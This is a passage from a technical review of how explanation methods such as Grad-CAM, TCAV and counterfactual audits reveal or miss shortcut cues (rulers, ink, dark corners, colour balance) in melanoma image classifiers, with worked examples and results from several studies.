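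One participant said that the disconnected lines in a sketch helped him confirm that a border was irregular, and that he would have judged the border differently if the outline had been smooth. But gaps between lines can appear because the program draws the lesion with a limited number of separate curves. A non-specialist could easily mistake these gaps for a sign of melanoma.

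## Heat maps and cues outside the lesion

Many of the systems described so far use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) to find the areas of an image that influenced a classifier's output. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Paccotacya-Yanque, Bissoto and Avila, 2024) reviewed 42 papers from 2020 to 2023 that explained dermoscopy classifiers. Of these, 32 used Grad-CAM or another method that scores pixels, and 18 used their explanations only as a quick check that the classifier focused on the lesion. Passing that check is weak evidence that it did, because of how Grad-CAM combines a network's responses.

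### How Grad-CAM produces a heat map

Grad-CAM works backwards from one output, such as the melanoma score S before its conversion to a value between 0 and 1:

1. The program records how strongly each filter in the last convolutional layer responds at each position. For a ResNet50 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. The grid for filter k is Aᵏ.
2. It calculates how fast S would rise if filter k responded slightly more strongly at position (i, j). This rate is the gradient, ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
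3. It averages the gradients over all Z positions (here 49) to get one weight, αₖ, for each filter.
4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds up the grids and replaces negative totals with zero.
5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, give formulas for steps 2 to 4, which in slightly simplified notation are

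αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The sum over k discards the information about which filter responded. Suppose that one square of the grid contains both an atypical pigment network and a ruler mark. One filter responds to the network's thick lines and another to the ruler, and neither responds anywhere else. (Real filters are rarely this tidy.) Two classifiers could weight them differently:

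| | Filter for network lines | Filter for ruler marks | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response in the square | 2.0 | 3.0 | – |
| Weight in classifier A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 |
| Weight in classifier B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0 |

The two heat maps are identical, but the map value comes mostly from the pigment network in classifier A and almost entirely from the ruler in classifier B. A dermatologist who saw either map would probably notice the pigment network and approve. Erasing the ruler would distinguish the classifiers because the value would fall to 1.4 for A and 0.2 for B.

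Replacing negative totals with zero hides more information. If the ruler counted against melanoma in classifier A, with a weight of −0.5, the total would be 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, and the square would look blank, hiding both a real criterion and the shortcut that cancelled it out.

Some researchers try to identify what a heat map is highlighting by comparing it with experts' drawings. Matas, Serrano and colleagues (2024) did this for basal cell carcinoma in *AI-Driven Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, using 334 images on which a dermatologist had outlined each diagnostic pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average heat in correctly classified images was 0.57 inside the outlines and 0.16 outside them. In misclassified images it was 0.33 inside and 0.14 outside.

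Matas and colleagues say that this explanation gives the pattern's name as well as its location. But the name comes from the dermatologist's drawing, and the network may have responded to something else in the same place. The lower heat in misclassified images might be a useful warning sign, but a clinician with a new patient has no drawing to compare with the map.

### Thirty classifiers with similar accuracy

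Young and colleagues were among the first to test heat maps systematically on melanoma classifiers. They trained 30 networks of the same type to separate melanomas from nevi in HAM10000, varying the image samples and training settings. The networks performed similarly, with a mean AUC of 0.85. Young and colleagues then examined a few of them with Grad-CAM and with Kernel SHAP, which hides many combinations of image regions and divides the score among the regions according to their contributions.

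They ran three checks, comparing maps with a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images:

- **Repeatability.** Running Grad-CAM twice on the same network and image gave identical maps. Kernel SHAP averaged 0.92, because it samples the combinations at random.
- **Dependence on the network.** They replaced the weights in selected layers with random numbers, starting near the output. The maps changed, by 23% for Grad-CAM and 17% for Kernel SHAP after the first replacement and by smaller amounts after that.
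- **Sensitivity to differences between networks.** Maps from three networks with the same AUC of 0.85 differed by about 20% on average.

The second check matters because earlier research found that some heat-map methods produce much the same picture whatever the network has learned. Such maps often just trace edges, which is especially misleading for skin lesions because dermatologists look for signs of melanoma at the border. A map that passes the check does depend on the network's weights, but it can still misrepresent how the network uses them.

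In the most striking example, two of the equally accurate networks classified the same melanoma differently. One was correct, with 99.9% confidence. The other classified it as a nevus with 99.6% confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, which appear when the round view of the dermatoscope doesn't fill the frame. Young and colleagues conclude that networks with the same AUC can use completely different rationales. The maps are consistent with that, although some of the 20% difference could come from the methods themselves. Either way, a hospital that chose between these networks by AUC alone would have had no warning about the dark corners.

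These are small networks from 2019, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data made the networks more likely to learn shortcuts. They still seem right that heat clearly on something irrelevant is a reason to disregard the prediction, but that heat on the lesion doesn't show that the network has learned anything clinically meaningful.

### Seven explanations of one classifier

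Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues compared seven explanation methods on one network, which separated melanomas from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.90. Four methods (Grad-CAM, the related Score-CAM, LIME and SHAP) scored pixels or regions. The other three (ACE, ICE and CME) explained the network through concepts, which are visual features that recur across images.

In the examples Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues show, most of the pixel-based methods highlighted objects such as adhesive patches, gel bubbles and ruler marks. When the maps did fall on the lesion, they covered so much of it that they explained the melanoma prediction only by the presence of a lesion. The methods also produced different maps, even for correct and confident predictions. The researchers reason that faithful methods should give similar results. At least some of these maps must therefore be poor guides to how the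 network made its predictions, unless the methods measure different things. Agreement wouldn't have been strong evidence that the maps were faithful either, because methods with the same weakness can make the same mistake.

ACE and ICE found concepts without human labels. For benign lesions, ICE's most important concepts included coloured patches and hair. The researchers found that such global methods revealed shortcuts faster than checking heat maps one image at a time. They struggled to interpret the melanoma concepts, whose image fragments often matched no annotated criterion or matched a different one each time.

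CME was easier to read. It predicts criteria from the network's internal responses, using labels from Derm7pt, and then fits a decision tree that computes the diagnosis from those criteria. The tree reproduced the network's outputs with an AUC of 0.88, and ICE had a reconstruction error of 11.8%. Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues take these figures to mean that about 10% of explanations are wrong, but neither figure measures the proportion of wrong explanations, which remains unknown. The comparison was also mostly visual, and the researchers took mainly a data scientist's point of view when judging how understandable the explanations were.

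### Concepts that fell on the border

A 2026 method promises concepts that have names and are faithful to an unmodified network. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, ask a language model for 25 short visual descriptions of each diagnosis. A second model, which scores how well images match text, estimates where each description applies. The program keeps these location maps, C, fixed and looks for the combination of network features, W, that best reproduces the network's responses, A:

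A ≈ CWᵀ

Each column of W then has a name from the start. To test whether the concepts matter, the program removes the most important ones and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The method's deletion score (higher is better) was 0.954 for photographs of the retina but only 0.418 for a classifier trained on HAM10000. Two methods that find unnamed concepts scored even lower on the skin images, at 0.366 and 0.254.

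The maps may explain this, since most concepts fell on the lesion's border and the surrounding skin. For nevi, "irregular shape" and "skin irregularity" formed a ring around the edge and left the pigmented centre blank. For melanoma, "surrounding redness" and "scaly patches" fell on the margin and the skin beside it. Basal cell carcinoma was the main exception, with concepts on the lesion itself.

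Akash and colleagues think the network relied on texture inside the lesion, such as the pigment network, which stayed intact when border concepts were removed. That is plausible, but the low deletion score shows only that the network could work without the named concepts. It could also have used a ruler or the colour of the lighting, if none of the 25 descriptions captured them. Part of the border pattern may come from the text-matching model, which chose the initial locations. The researchers report the result as a limitation and advise against reading the concepts as complete clinical reasoning.

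### Ink and erased lesions

Heat maps can suggest that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but experiments that change the images provide stronger evidence. The best-known example is a 2019 study of surgical ink by Winkler and colleagues. According to Rahman and colleagues, skin markings raised the melanoma scores of a certified convolutional network and cut its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means false alarms would rise from about 16 to 54 per 100 benign lesions. Doctors often mark lesions they intend to remove, so ink may have been more common beside melanomas in the training images.

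Ink could also mislead classifiers that make finer distinctions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that estimates whether a melanoma has grown into deeper skin. The researchers kept images with surgical markings because they reasoned that ink was less of a problem when every lesion was a melanoma, but they acknowledged a theoretical risk that the outlined melanomas were the thicker, more suspicious-looking ones.

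Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesion itself. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and trained and tested networks on versions with less and less clinical information. A year later, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUC for separating malignant from benign lesions:

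| What the network saw | Trained and tested on ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on the Atlas | ISIC with a neutral background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 |

With the largest box, the images showed little besides a margin of skin and any objects in it, yet the network's AUC of 0.711 was well above chance. A control network trained on blank images scored 0.50. The researchers note that 157 German dermatologists had reached only 0.67 on a benchmark of 100 images with the lesions in full view. The benchmark used different images, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result does show that a respectable score is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise disease.

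The box also revealed some clinical information, because it moved with the lesion and, above a minimum size, grew to cover larger lesions. With the largest box and a neutral background, the images contained almost no information except the box's size and position, but the network still scored 0.598. By that measure, about half of the original 0.211 above chance came from the background and half from the box. Lesion size is a legitimate sign of melanoma in a clinic, but in these photographs it also depends on the magnification.

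These networks were trained on images without a visible lesion, so they could use only what was left. Their results show that the background contains information about the diagnosis, but a network trained on images with visible lesions might make little use of it. The top row of the table is more relevant to ordinary classifiers. Replacing the background lowered the AUC from 0.863 to 0.815, so the background contributed, but much less than the lesion did. Some of that contribution may be legitimate, since the surrounding skin can be relevant to a diagnosis.

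In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues also gave a network the full image together with a map of five annotated features, including streaks and globules, but its performance didn't improve. Networks given only the annotated features did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion. The annotations were coarse, recording where a pigment network was but not whether it was atypical, so these results are weak evidence against the criteria themselves. They do suggest that giving a network clinical features won't necessarily improve its performance.

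### Seven artefacts and a failed remedy

To find out which cues the classifiers were using, Bissoto and colleagues labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand in all 3,466 images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. Networks learned to detect these easily, with AUCs between 0.85 and 0.98 on ISIC, but no artefact correlated strongly with malignancy. The classifiers may have combined several weak cues, though the researchers think it more likely that they relied on differences too subtle for people to notice, such as small variations in equipment or procedure.

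They found Grad-CAM too coarse to settle the question, so they picked images with an obvious artefact and looked up which other images the network represented most similarly. A network trained on whole images grouped pictures by oval outlines, whether the outline came from dark corners, a gel bubble, an ink marking or the edge of a large lesion. The evidence is a handful of selected examples. But if one internal feature responds to both a lesion's border and a ring of ink, a clinical explanation that calls it either "border" or "ink" is inaccurate.

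The researchers then tested whether training could remove the shortcuts. They built "trap sets", in which the artefacts predicted one diagnosis in the training images and the opposite diagnosis in the test images, so a network that relied on artefacts would do badly on the test. The training method, Learning Not to Learn, adds an output layer for each artefact. Each added layer learns to detect its artefact, while the shared layers beneath receive the reversed training signal and learn to make the artefact harder to detect.

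Without the remedy, ResNet18 scored 0.447 on the trap test, worse than guessing. The remedy raised this to 0.514, but a neutral background did better, at 0.624. On ordinary dermoscopic images from the Atlas, the remedy raised the same network's score from 0.722 to 0.760. The paper highlights a larger gain on the Atlas's non-dermoscopic photographs, from 0.634 to 0.701, but this compares two different architectures, so some of it may not be due to the remedy. With ResNet18 in both cases, the score rose from 0.658 to 0.682.

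In 2020, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that current methods were not ready to solve the problem. They had tested only one leading method, but it failed even though they knew which artefacts to target and had labelled every one. They had also trained all the networks with augmentation, including random crops, rotations and changes of hue, but this did not remove the shortcuts.

### Why lesion criteria can't name a ruler

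If a ruler in the image affects the classifier's output, a surrogate rule that uses only lesion criteria either misses that effect, as the border rule did with ink, or attributes it to a criterion that often appears alongside rulers.

Suppose that a ruler adds 2 to a classifier's z (the number that it converts into a malignancy score), while irregular streaks have no effect. Rulers appear in 60% of the images with irregular streaks and in 10% of those without. Researchers who fit a simple model with streaks as its only input would find that streaks raise z by

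2 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.0

The explanation would be "irregular streaks raised the score", and more images of the same kind would make the estimate of 1.0 more precise without correcting it. Adding rulers to the list of inputs would correct it, but someone would first have to suspect that rulers affect the score. With rulers included, the model could compare images with and without streaks among those that contain a ruler.

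Paccotacya-Yanque and colleagues warn that CME can hide shortcuts and make users believe that the network is working as it should, because it translates everything in the network into the criteria provided. A heat map is less informative in most respects, but it doesn't depend on predefined criteria and can mark a ruler in the corner of an image.

Even a classifier with the diagnostic criteria built in has no term for a ruler. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 design, a ruler that affected the diagnosis might be displayed as "radial lines". The dermatologist could reject that criterion, but only if the lesion clearly had no radial lines.

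Both heat maps and rule-based explanations miss some cues. DeGrave and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, audited five dermatology classifiers and found that the classifiers used colour balance as well as pigmentation. Colour balance affects every pixel, so a heat map has no particular region to mark, and no dermatologist's checklist includes it.

### Adding artefacts to the vocabulary

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision*, respond by adding artefacts to the vocabulary and letting people forbid the model to use them. The procedure has four stages:

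1. A program produces Grad-CAM maps for a sample of training images and groups images with similar maps and appearance. People inspect the groups, name them and discard the unhelpful ones. In a combined dataset from ISIC 2019 and 2020, this revealed dark corners, dark borders, rulers, hair and air pockets.
2. For each of these five artefacts and 12 clinical concepts from Derm7pt, the researchers collect 70 images with the concept and 70 without. As in MelanomaNet, a linear classifier then gives each concept a direction in the network's internal features.
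3. The program converts each image's features into 17 concept scores, and a small new network computes the diagnosis from these scores and expresses its reasoning as logical rules.
4. A person supplies an instruction such as "never focus on rulers", and the model trains again with a penalty for disobeying it.

If hₖ is the score for concept k, ŷ is the model's output and Hₖ is 1 for forbidden concepts and 0 for the rest, the penalty for one image is, in simplified form,

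λ × Σ (Hₖ × ∂ŷ/∂hₖ)²

The derivative measures how much the output would change if the ruler score changed slightly. A large λ (2,000 in the main experiment) pushes the derivative towards zero. One instruction covers the whole dataset, so nobody has to mark the rulers in individual images.

To test the method, Yan and colleagues assembled ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 real images in five parts. In each part, every training image of one diagnosis contained a particular artefact, and the test images broke that link. The table shows accuracy for both diagnoses together, in percent:

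| Artefact and the diagnosis it accompanied | Ordinary network | With concepts, no instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Hair, benign | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The improvement for dark corners was large: the ordinary network recognised 23.5% of melanomas in the test images, and the corrected one recognised 85.0%. Translating the features into concepts without the instruction made almost no difference, so the benefit came from the correction. The other gains are less certain. For rulers, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, but its standard deviation across training runs was more than 6 points.

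The method also addresses the problem that the same artefact can point to different diagnoses. Dark corners were more common in melanoma images in Yan's data, but one of Young's networks appeared to treat them as a sign of a nevus. A dermatologist therefore can't learn a general correction such as "discount the score if the corners are dark". The artefacts have to be identified again for each classifier and its training data.

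People can still forbid only the cues they have found and named. The search for those cues begins with Grad-CAM maps, so a ruler lying across the lesion could end up in a group that looks clinically reasonable, and a colour cast might not form a group at all. ConfDerm is also an easy case because each part has one strong, visible artefact. In ordinary data, Bissoto and colleagues found several weak correlations and suspected others that nobody could see.

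The model identifies the clinical concepts in its vocabulary much less reliably than the artefacts. On test images, it identified all five artefacts with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy for the 12 clinical concepts ranged from 62.5% for irregular streaks to 77.5%. The corrected model would therefore often be wrong about whether irregular streaks were present, although Yan and colleagues say it bases its predictions on meaningful clinical concepts.

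A forbidden artefact can also affect the model's output through another concept's score. The concept scores measure how far an image's features point in each concept's direction, and the directions for rulers and irregular streaks need not be at right angles. If they overlap by 0.4, a ruler that adds 2 to the ruler score also adds 0.8 to the streak score. The model could then satisfy the rule "never focus on rulers" while its output still changed with the ruler, and its logical rule would include only streaks.

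Yan and colleagues used the same technique to reduce the effect of skin tone by preventing the model from using the concept "dark skin". On ordinary photographs of the darkest skin types, the AUC rose from 0.579 (standard deviation 0.015) to 0.600 (0.018), still well below the 0.653 for the lightest skin types.

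## Testing explanations against classifiers with known targets

Counterfactual images can expose cues that heat maps miss, such as colour balance. To make one, a program alters an image until the classifier's output changes, and a dermatologist then describes what is different. But the program may also alter things that had no influence on the output, so this method needs checking too. The most direct check is to apply it to classifiers that researchers have trained to detect one criterion and see whether the dermatologist identifies that criterion.

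### An audit of five classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, audited five classifiers with counterfactual images. The journal Nature Biomedical Engineering published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023). The five were:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier known for its claim of "dermatologist-level" performance
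- ModelDerm, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a three-network imitation of the 90-network winner of a 2020 competition

None of them did well on 282 photographs from Stanford's clinics, the only test images known to be absent from all their training data.

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained two image generators, one on dermoscopic images and one on ordinary photographs. They trained each generator to produce images that a second network couldn't tell from real ones, that received a chosen score from the classifier, and that the generator could convert back into the original. The last requirement keeps the altered lesion similar to the real one, but they had to relax it considerably because otherwise the changes were too small to see.

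They also fixed a flaw in the earlier technique, which compared each generated picture with real images that had received the chosen score. Suppose that high-scoring images often contain rulers, although rulers don't affect the classifier's scores. The generator would learn to add rulers to its "malignant" pictures to make them look typical, and anyone who compared the pictures would wrongly conclude that rulers raise the score. The revised version compares generated pictures with real images in general, so adding rulers to the "malignant" ones no longer helps them match.

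The generator makes a benign version and a malignant version of each original lesion. Comparing these two with each other, instead of with the original, cancels out any change the generator makes to every picture. For one lesion that Scanoma classified as malignant, the benign version scored 0.08. It had lighter, more even pigmentation and fewer brown spots on the surrounding skin.

DeGrave and colleagues kept a lesion only if, for all five classifiers, both versions fell on the intended sides of the decision threshold and two dermatologists found no obvious artefacts. That left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs, each with one pair per classifier, for a total of 960 pairs. The selection makes comparisons between classifiers fair, but it may have removed unusual lesions that the generators handled badly.

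The same two dermatologists then studied the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was meant to look malignant. In each pair, they chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of options, but the dermatologists could still add to it.

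### Clinical and non-clinical cues

The table shows the main differences that the dermatologists recorded.

| Difference | Classifiers | Version in which it was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | All five | Usually malignant |
| Atypical pigment network | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, on dermoscopic images | Malignant |
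| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Several | Depends on the classifier |
| Hair | Several | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Most | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | All five, on photographs | Malignant |

Darker pigmentation in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier and appeared in most pairs. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on ordinary photographs, which makes its reversal on dermoscopic images less surprising. Some classifiers, most clearly SIIM-ISIC, also responded to a blue-white veil. The classifiers therefore used some of the evidence dermatologists use, along with features of the surrounding skin that affected their outputs inconsistently.

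Some of those features may not be shortcuts. Brown spots can be a sign of sun damage, and DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), cites evidence that sun-damaged skin is more common around melanomas than around benign nevi. That could justify treating the spots as a warning sign, but some of the five classifiers treated them as evidence that a lesion was benign.

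The pink tint is harder to defend as a diagnostic cue. It often covered the whole image evenly, and in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave attributes it to lighting or colour balance. The researchers also tested it without a generator, by mathematically shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images received lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 for DeepDerm. A clinic could presumably cause a similar colour shift by replacing a lamp or a camera.

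This test also shows that how often dermatologists note a difference is a poor measure of how much it affects a classifier's scores. They noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in up to 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm's scores changed the most when the researchers altered the colour.

The study confirmed only colour this way, because no available technique could reliably add an atypical pigment network without changing anything else. DeGrave also altered brightness, but the results depended on the method. It is therefore unclear whether the darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions reflects a response to skin tone, lighting or both. The generators may rarely change a lesion's size, so the absence of size from the table isn't evidence that the classifiers ignored it.

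The dermatologists agreed with Scanoma more than with any other classifier about which picture looked more malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. Using cues that look sensible to a dermatologist didn't make a classifier better at diagnosis.

### How TCAV works

Another way to audit a classifier is to look for a criterion among its internal responses, as MelanomaNet does for four visual concepts. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique as testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). DeGrave decided against it because of doubts about its validity, in particular its assumption that a single direction in the network's responses represents each concept well.

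To test for streaks, a researcher trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's responses to images with streaks from its responses to random images. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the images with streaks.

If f(x) stands for the layer's responses to image x, and h for the part of the network that turns those responses into the melanoma output z, the sensitivity of the output to streaks is

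S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This measures how quickly z would rise if the layer's responses moved slightly in the direction of streaks. The TCAV score is the share of melanoma images for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of melanoma images with S(x) > 0) / (number of melanoma images)

If moving towards streaks would raise the output for 133 of 166 melanomas, the score is 0.80. The score uses only the sign of each effect, so a weak effect and a strong one can give the same score.

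Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This guards against meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may still represent something other than its label. When they built a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort images of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, possibly because of the ties and suits in the pictures. A vector for streaks could pick up the dark colour of the lesions that tend to have streaks.

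In 2020, *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* applied TCAV to a network from a leading competition entry, using criteria from Derm7pt and a second annotated dataset. It concluded that the network used disease-related concepts correctly. But the study showed only that the TCAV scores were plausible, because nobody knew what the network relied on.

### A knob for each criterion

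In a 2026 preprint, Rahman and colleagues tested TCAV and a counterfactual audit on the same classifiers, including some with known targets. Their image generator is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. Seven numbers between 0 and 1, which they call knobs, guide this process, one for each criterion on the 7-point checklist.

To measure a classifier's response to pigmentation, for instance, the researchers generated a series of pictures in which the pigmentation setting rose from 0 to 1. The other six settings, the initial noise and the intended average colour stayed the same. The effect is the average change in z between the two ends of the series. The main analysis used 64 series that started from the criteria of real benign lesions and 64 that started from those of real melanomas. Two further starting points were artificial profiles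 of a typical benign lesion and a typical melanoma.

The generator was trained on images from ISIC 2020, a public dataset without expert labels for the criteria, so a concept bottleneck model trained on Derm7pt estimated the labels. A second model, trained separately on Derm7pt, was used to check whether adjusting a generator control had changed the intended criterion.

With ordinary random noise, about 80% of the artificial-profile pictures had average colours outside the normal range for real lesions, because the average colour of the noise carried over into the finished picture. A classifier's response to these unusual colours could have been mistaken for a response to a criterion. Adjusting the noise reduced the share of pictures with abnormal colours to between 7% and 13%.

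Only four of the seven knobs worked acceptably: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures. Each raised its own criterion more than any other knob did. The knobs for veil, streaks, and dots and globules failed this test, so the audit provides little evidence about those criteria. Even the four better knobs had side effects. Turning up the pigmentation knob raised the second model's pigmentation output by 3.2 standard deviations but its veil output by 7.2.

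### Why the first controls failed

Rahman and colleagues first trained two control classifiers, one for pigmentation and one for the blue-whitish veil. Each learned to separate the quarter of training images with the highest estimates for its criterion from the quarter with the lowest. They had written the passing condition into their code beforehand, requiring the matching knob to produce the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points.

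The pigmentation control passed from all four, and the veil control failed from all four. By the researchers' own rule, the audit was invalid.

They traced the failure to the control. Veils are so rare in ISIC 2020 that only 41 of its 33,126 images had a veil estimate of 0.5 or more. The "veil" group contained about 1,130 images, so nearly all of its images showed little or no sign of a veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and by 1.12, in the opposite direction, in pigment network. The groups were therefore easier to separate by these other two features than by veils.

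The audit's result fitted this explanation. Turning either the vascular or the pigmentation knob raised the control's output by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil knob. The audit probably described the classifier better than the classifier's label did. But the veil knob was one of the unreliable knobs, so a sound veil control might also have failed.

TCAV passed the same flawed control. Its example images of veils came from the same estimates as the control's labels, so both mixed the same criteria. A method can therefore pass a known-target test when its examples contain the same error as the test's labels.

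### Matched pairs

Rahman and colleagues built better controls by pairing images. For pigmentation, they matched each image with a high estimate to one with a low estimate, the same diagnosis and the closest available values for the other six criteria. Vessels and pigment networks are about equally common in both groups, so they would do little to help a classifier trained on these pairs tell the groups apart. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target criterion and by no more than 0.16 in any other.

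Each of the four usable criteria had four trained controls, three ResNet-50 networks and one vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The audit correctly identified the target of all 16 controls.

These controls had their own circularity because the model that labelled the pairs had also labelled the generator's training data. Any mistake it made could appear in both the control and the knob. The researchers therefore built new pairs with labels from the second model. The audit passed all 12 of these controls, which covered pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. Regression structures remained untested because they yielded only 37 pairs, below the researchers' minimum of 50. This check reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since both models learned the criteria from Derm7pt, where lesions with identical criteria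 can have different diagnoses.

The table compares the audit with three other methods on the original 16 controls. Agreement is the rank correlation between a method's results for pairs of classifiers, where 1 means that the method ranks the effects identically for both classifiers in a pair.

| Method | Targets recovered | Agreement between retrained copies | Agreement between different classifiers |
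|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TCAV, Rahman and colleagues' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV, from the software library Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Regression on real images | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

The difference between 16 and 11 is less decisive than it seems. The four controls for each criterion share their training pairs, so the audit passed four largely separate tests rather than 16. TCAV failed on all four vision transformers but recovered the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50 controls, missing one for pigmentation. The pass marks also differed, with TCAV required to rank the target first in six of eight settings. The fairest reading is that the audit worked on both types of network and this version of TCAV worked only on ResNet-50.

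The agreement figures are a stronger argument against TCAV. Retrained copies have the same architecture and training images and differ only in their random starting conditions. They could still learn different cues, as Young's 30 networks seem to have done, but the audit found that these copies responded similarly. This suggests that much of the variation in TCAV's results came from TCAV itself.

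### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

Part of the reason lies in the mathematics of the last layers. After the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the network only averages each filter's responses and multiplies the averages by fixed weights, w. The gradient is then the same for every image, and the sensitivity becomes

S = w · v

This expression does not depend on the image, so either all the melanomas count toward the TCAV score or none do. The score is 1 if the expression is positive and 0 if it is negative.

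Suppose a network has just two filters, with weights of 0.8 and −0.3. A concept vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, so the score is 1 and the criterion appears to matter for every melanoma. If a different set of random images changed the vector to (0.3, 0.95), the result would be 0.24 − 0.285 = −0.045. The score would drop to 0, and the criterion would appear to matter for no melanomas.

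The Captum version used only the last layers, and 95.8% of its scores were exactly 0 or 1, so a TCAV score of 1.0 from a final layer is weak evidence that the concept matters to the classifier. Rahman and colleagues limit their criticism to the versions and layers they tested, which seems right because earlier layers don't have this problem.

### Regression on real images

The regression in the table predicts a classifier's outputs on real images from the seven criteria and the average colour, so it needs no generated images. It works much like the simple model that wrongly attributed a ruler's effect to irregular streaks. It recovered every target and was the most stable method.

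Matched controls can't reveal the regression's main weakness, however. It goes wrong when criteria occur together, and matching removes most of that overlap. The regression disagreed with the audit on six classifiers trained to detect melanoma in ISIC 2020, where the criteria do occur together. According to the regression, regression structures counted against melanoma in all six, but turning up the audit's knob for these structures raised the melanoma output of all six. Rahman and colleagues could not explain the contradiction. Both methods had perfect results on the controls, but at least one must be misleading here, unless the knob is changing something other than regression structures.

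### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

The researchers also tested whether the audit would find effects that weren't there. They trained a classifier on images whose melanoma labels they had shuffled at random, so that it couldn't learn what melanoma looks like. Its largest response was 2.3% of the typical figure for the melanoma classifiers, well below the researchers' limit of 25%.

That reassuring result came mostly from the scale of the outputs. The shuffled-label classifier gave almost the same output for every image, so no knob could change that output much. When the researchers divided each classifier's responses by the normal spread of its outputs, the ratio rose from 2.3% to 47%.

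They then trained 17 more classifiers, for a total of 18. In 13% of the tests on these classifiers, a knob had a statistically significant positive effect. Under the original rule, which is based on the knob with the largest effect, four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector.

The significance test went wrong because it treated each series of generated pictures as a separate piece of evidence. The output of a network with meaningless training still varies between images, and if darker pictures raise it slightly but consistently, 64 series are enough to make the effect significant. Generating more pictures would lower the P value without making the finding more meaningful. The relevant comparison is with other classifiers, especially ones that have learned nothing about melanoma.

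Rahman and colleagues therefore devised a stricter measure. It takes the effect of the target knob, subtracts the largest effect of any other knob, and divides the result by the spread of the classifier's outputs. Across both sets of matched controls, the measure separated all 8 controls for pigment network, all 8 for vascular structures and 7 of 8 for pigmentation from every shuffled-label classifier. Four controls for regression structures passed, but this is weak evidence because the margins for that feature were close to zero.

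### The pigmentation effect

The pigmentation finding held up best. Turning up the generator's pigmentation control raised the melanoma output of all 15 classifiers trained on ISIC 2020, by 3.12 on average, enough to move a score from 0.10 to 0.72. It also raised the output of all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01. Those six had different training images but were tested on pictures from the same generator, so they don't provide an independent check of the generator.

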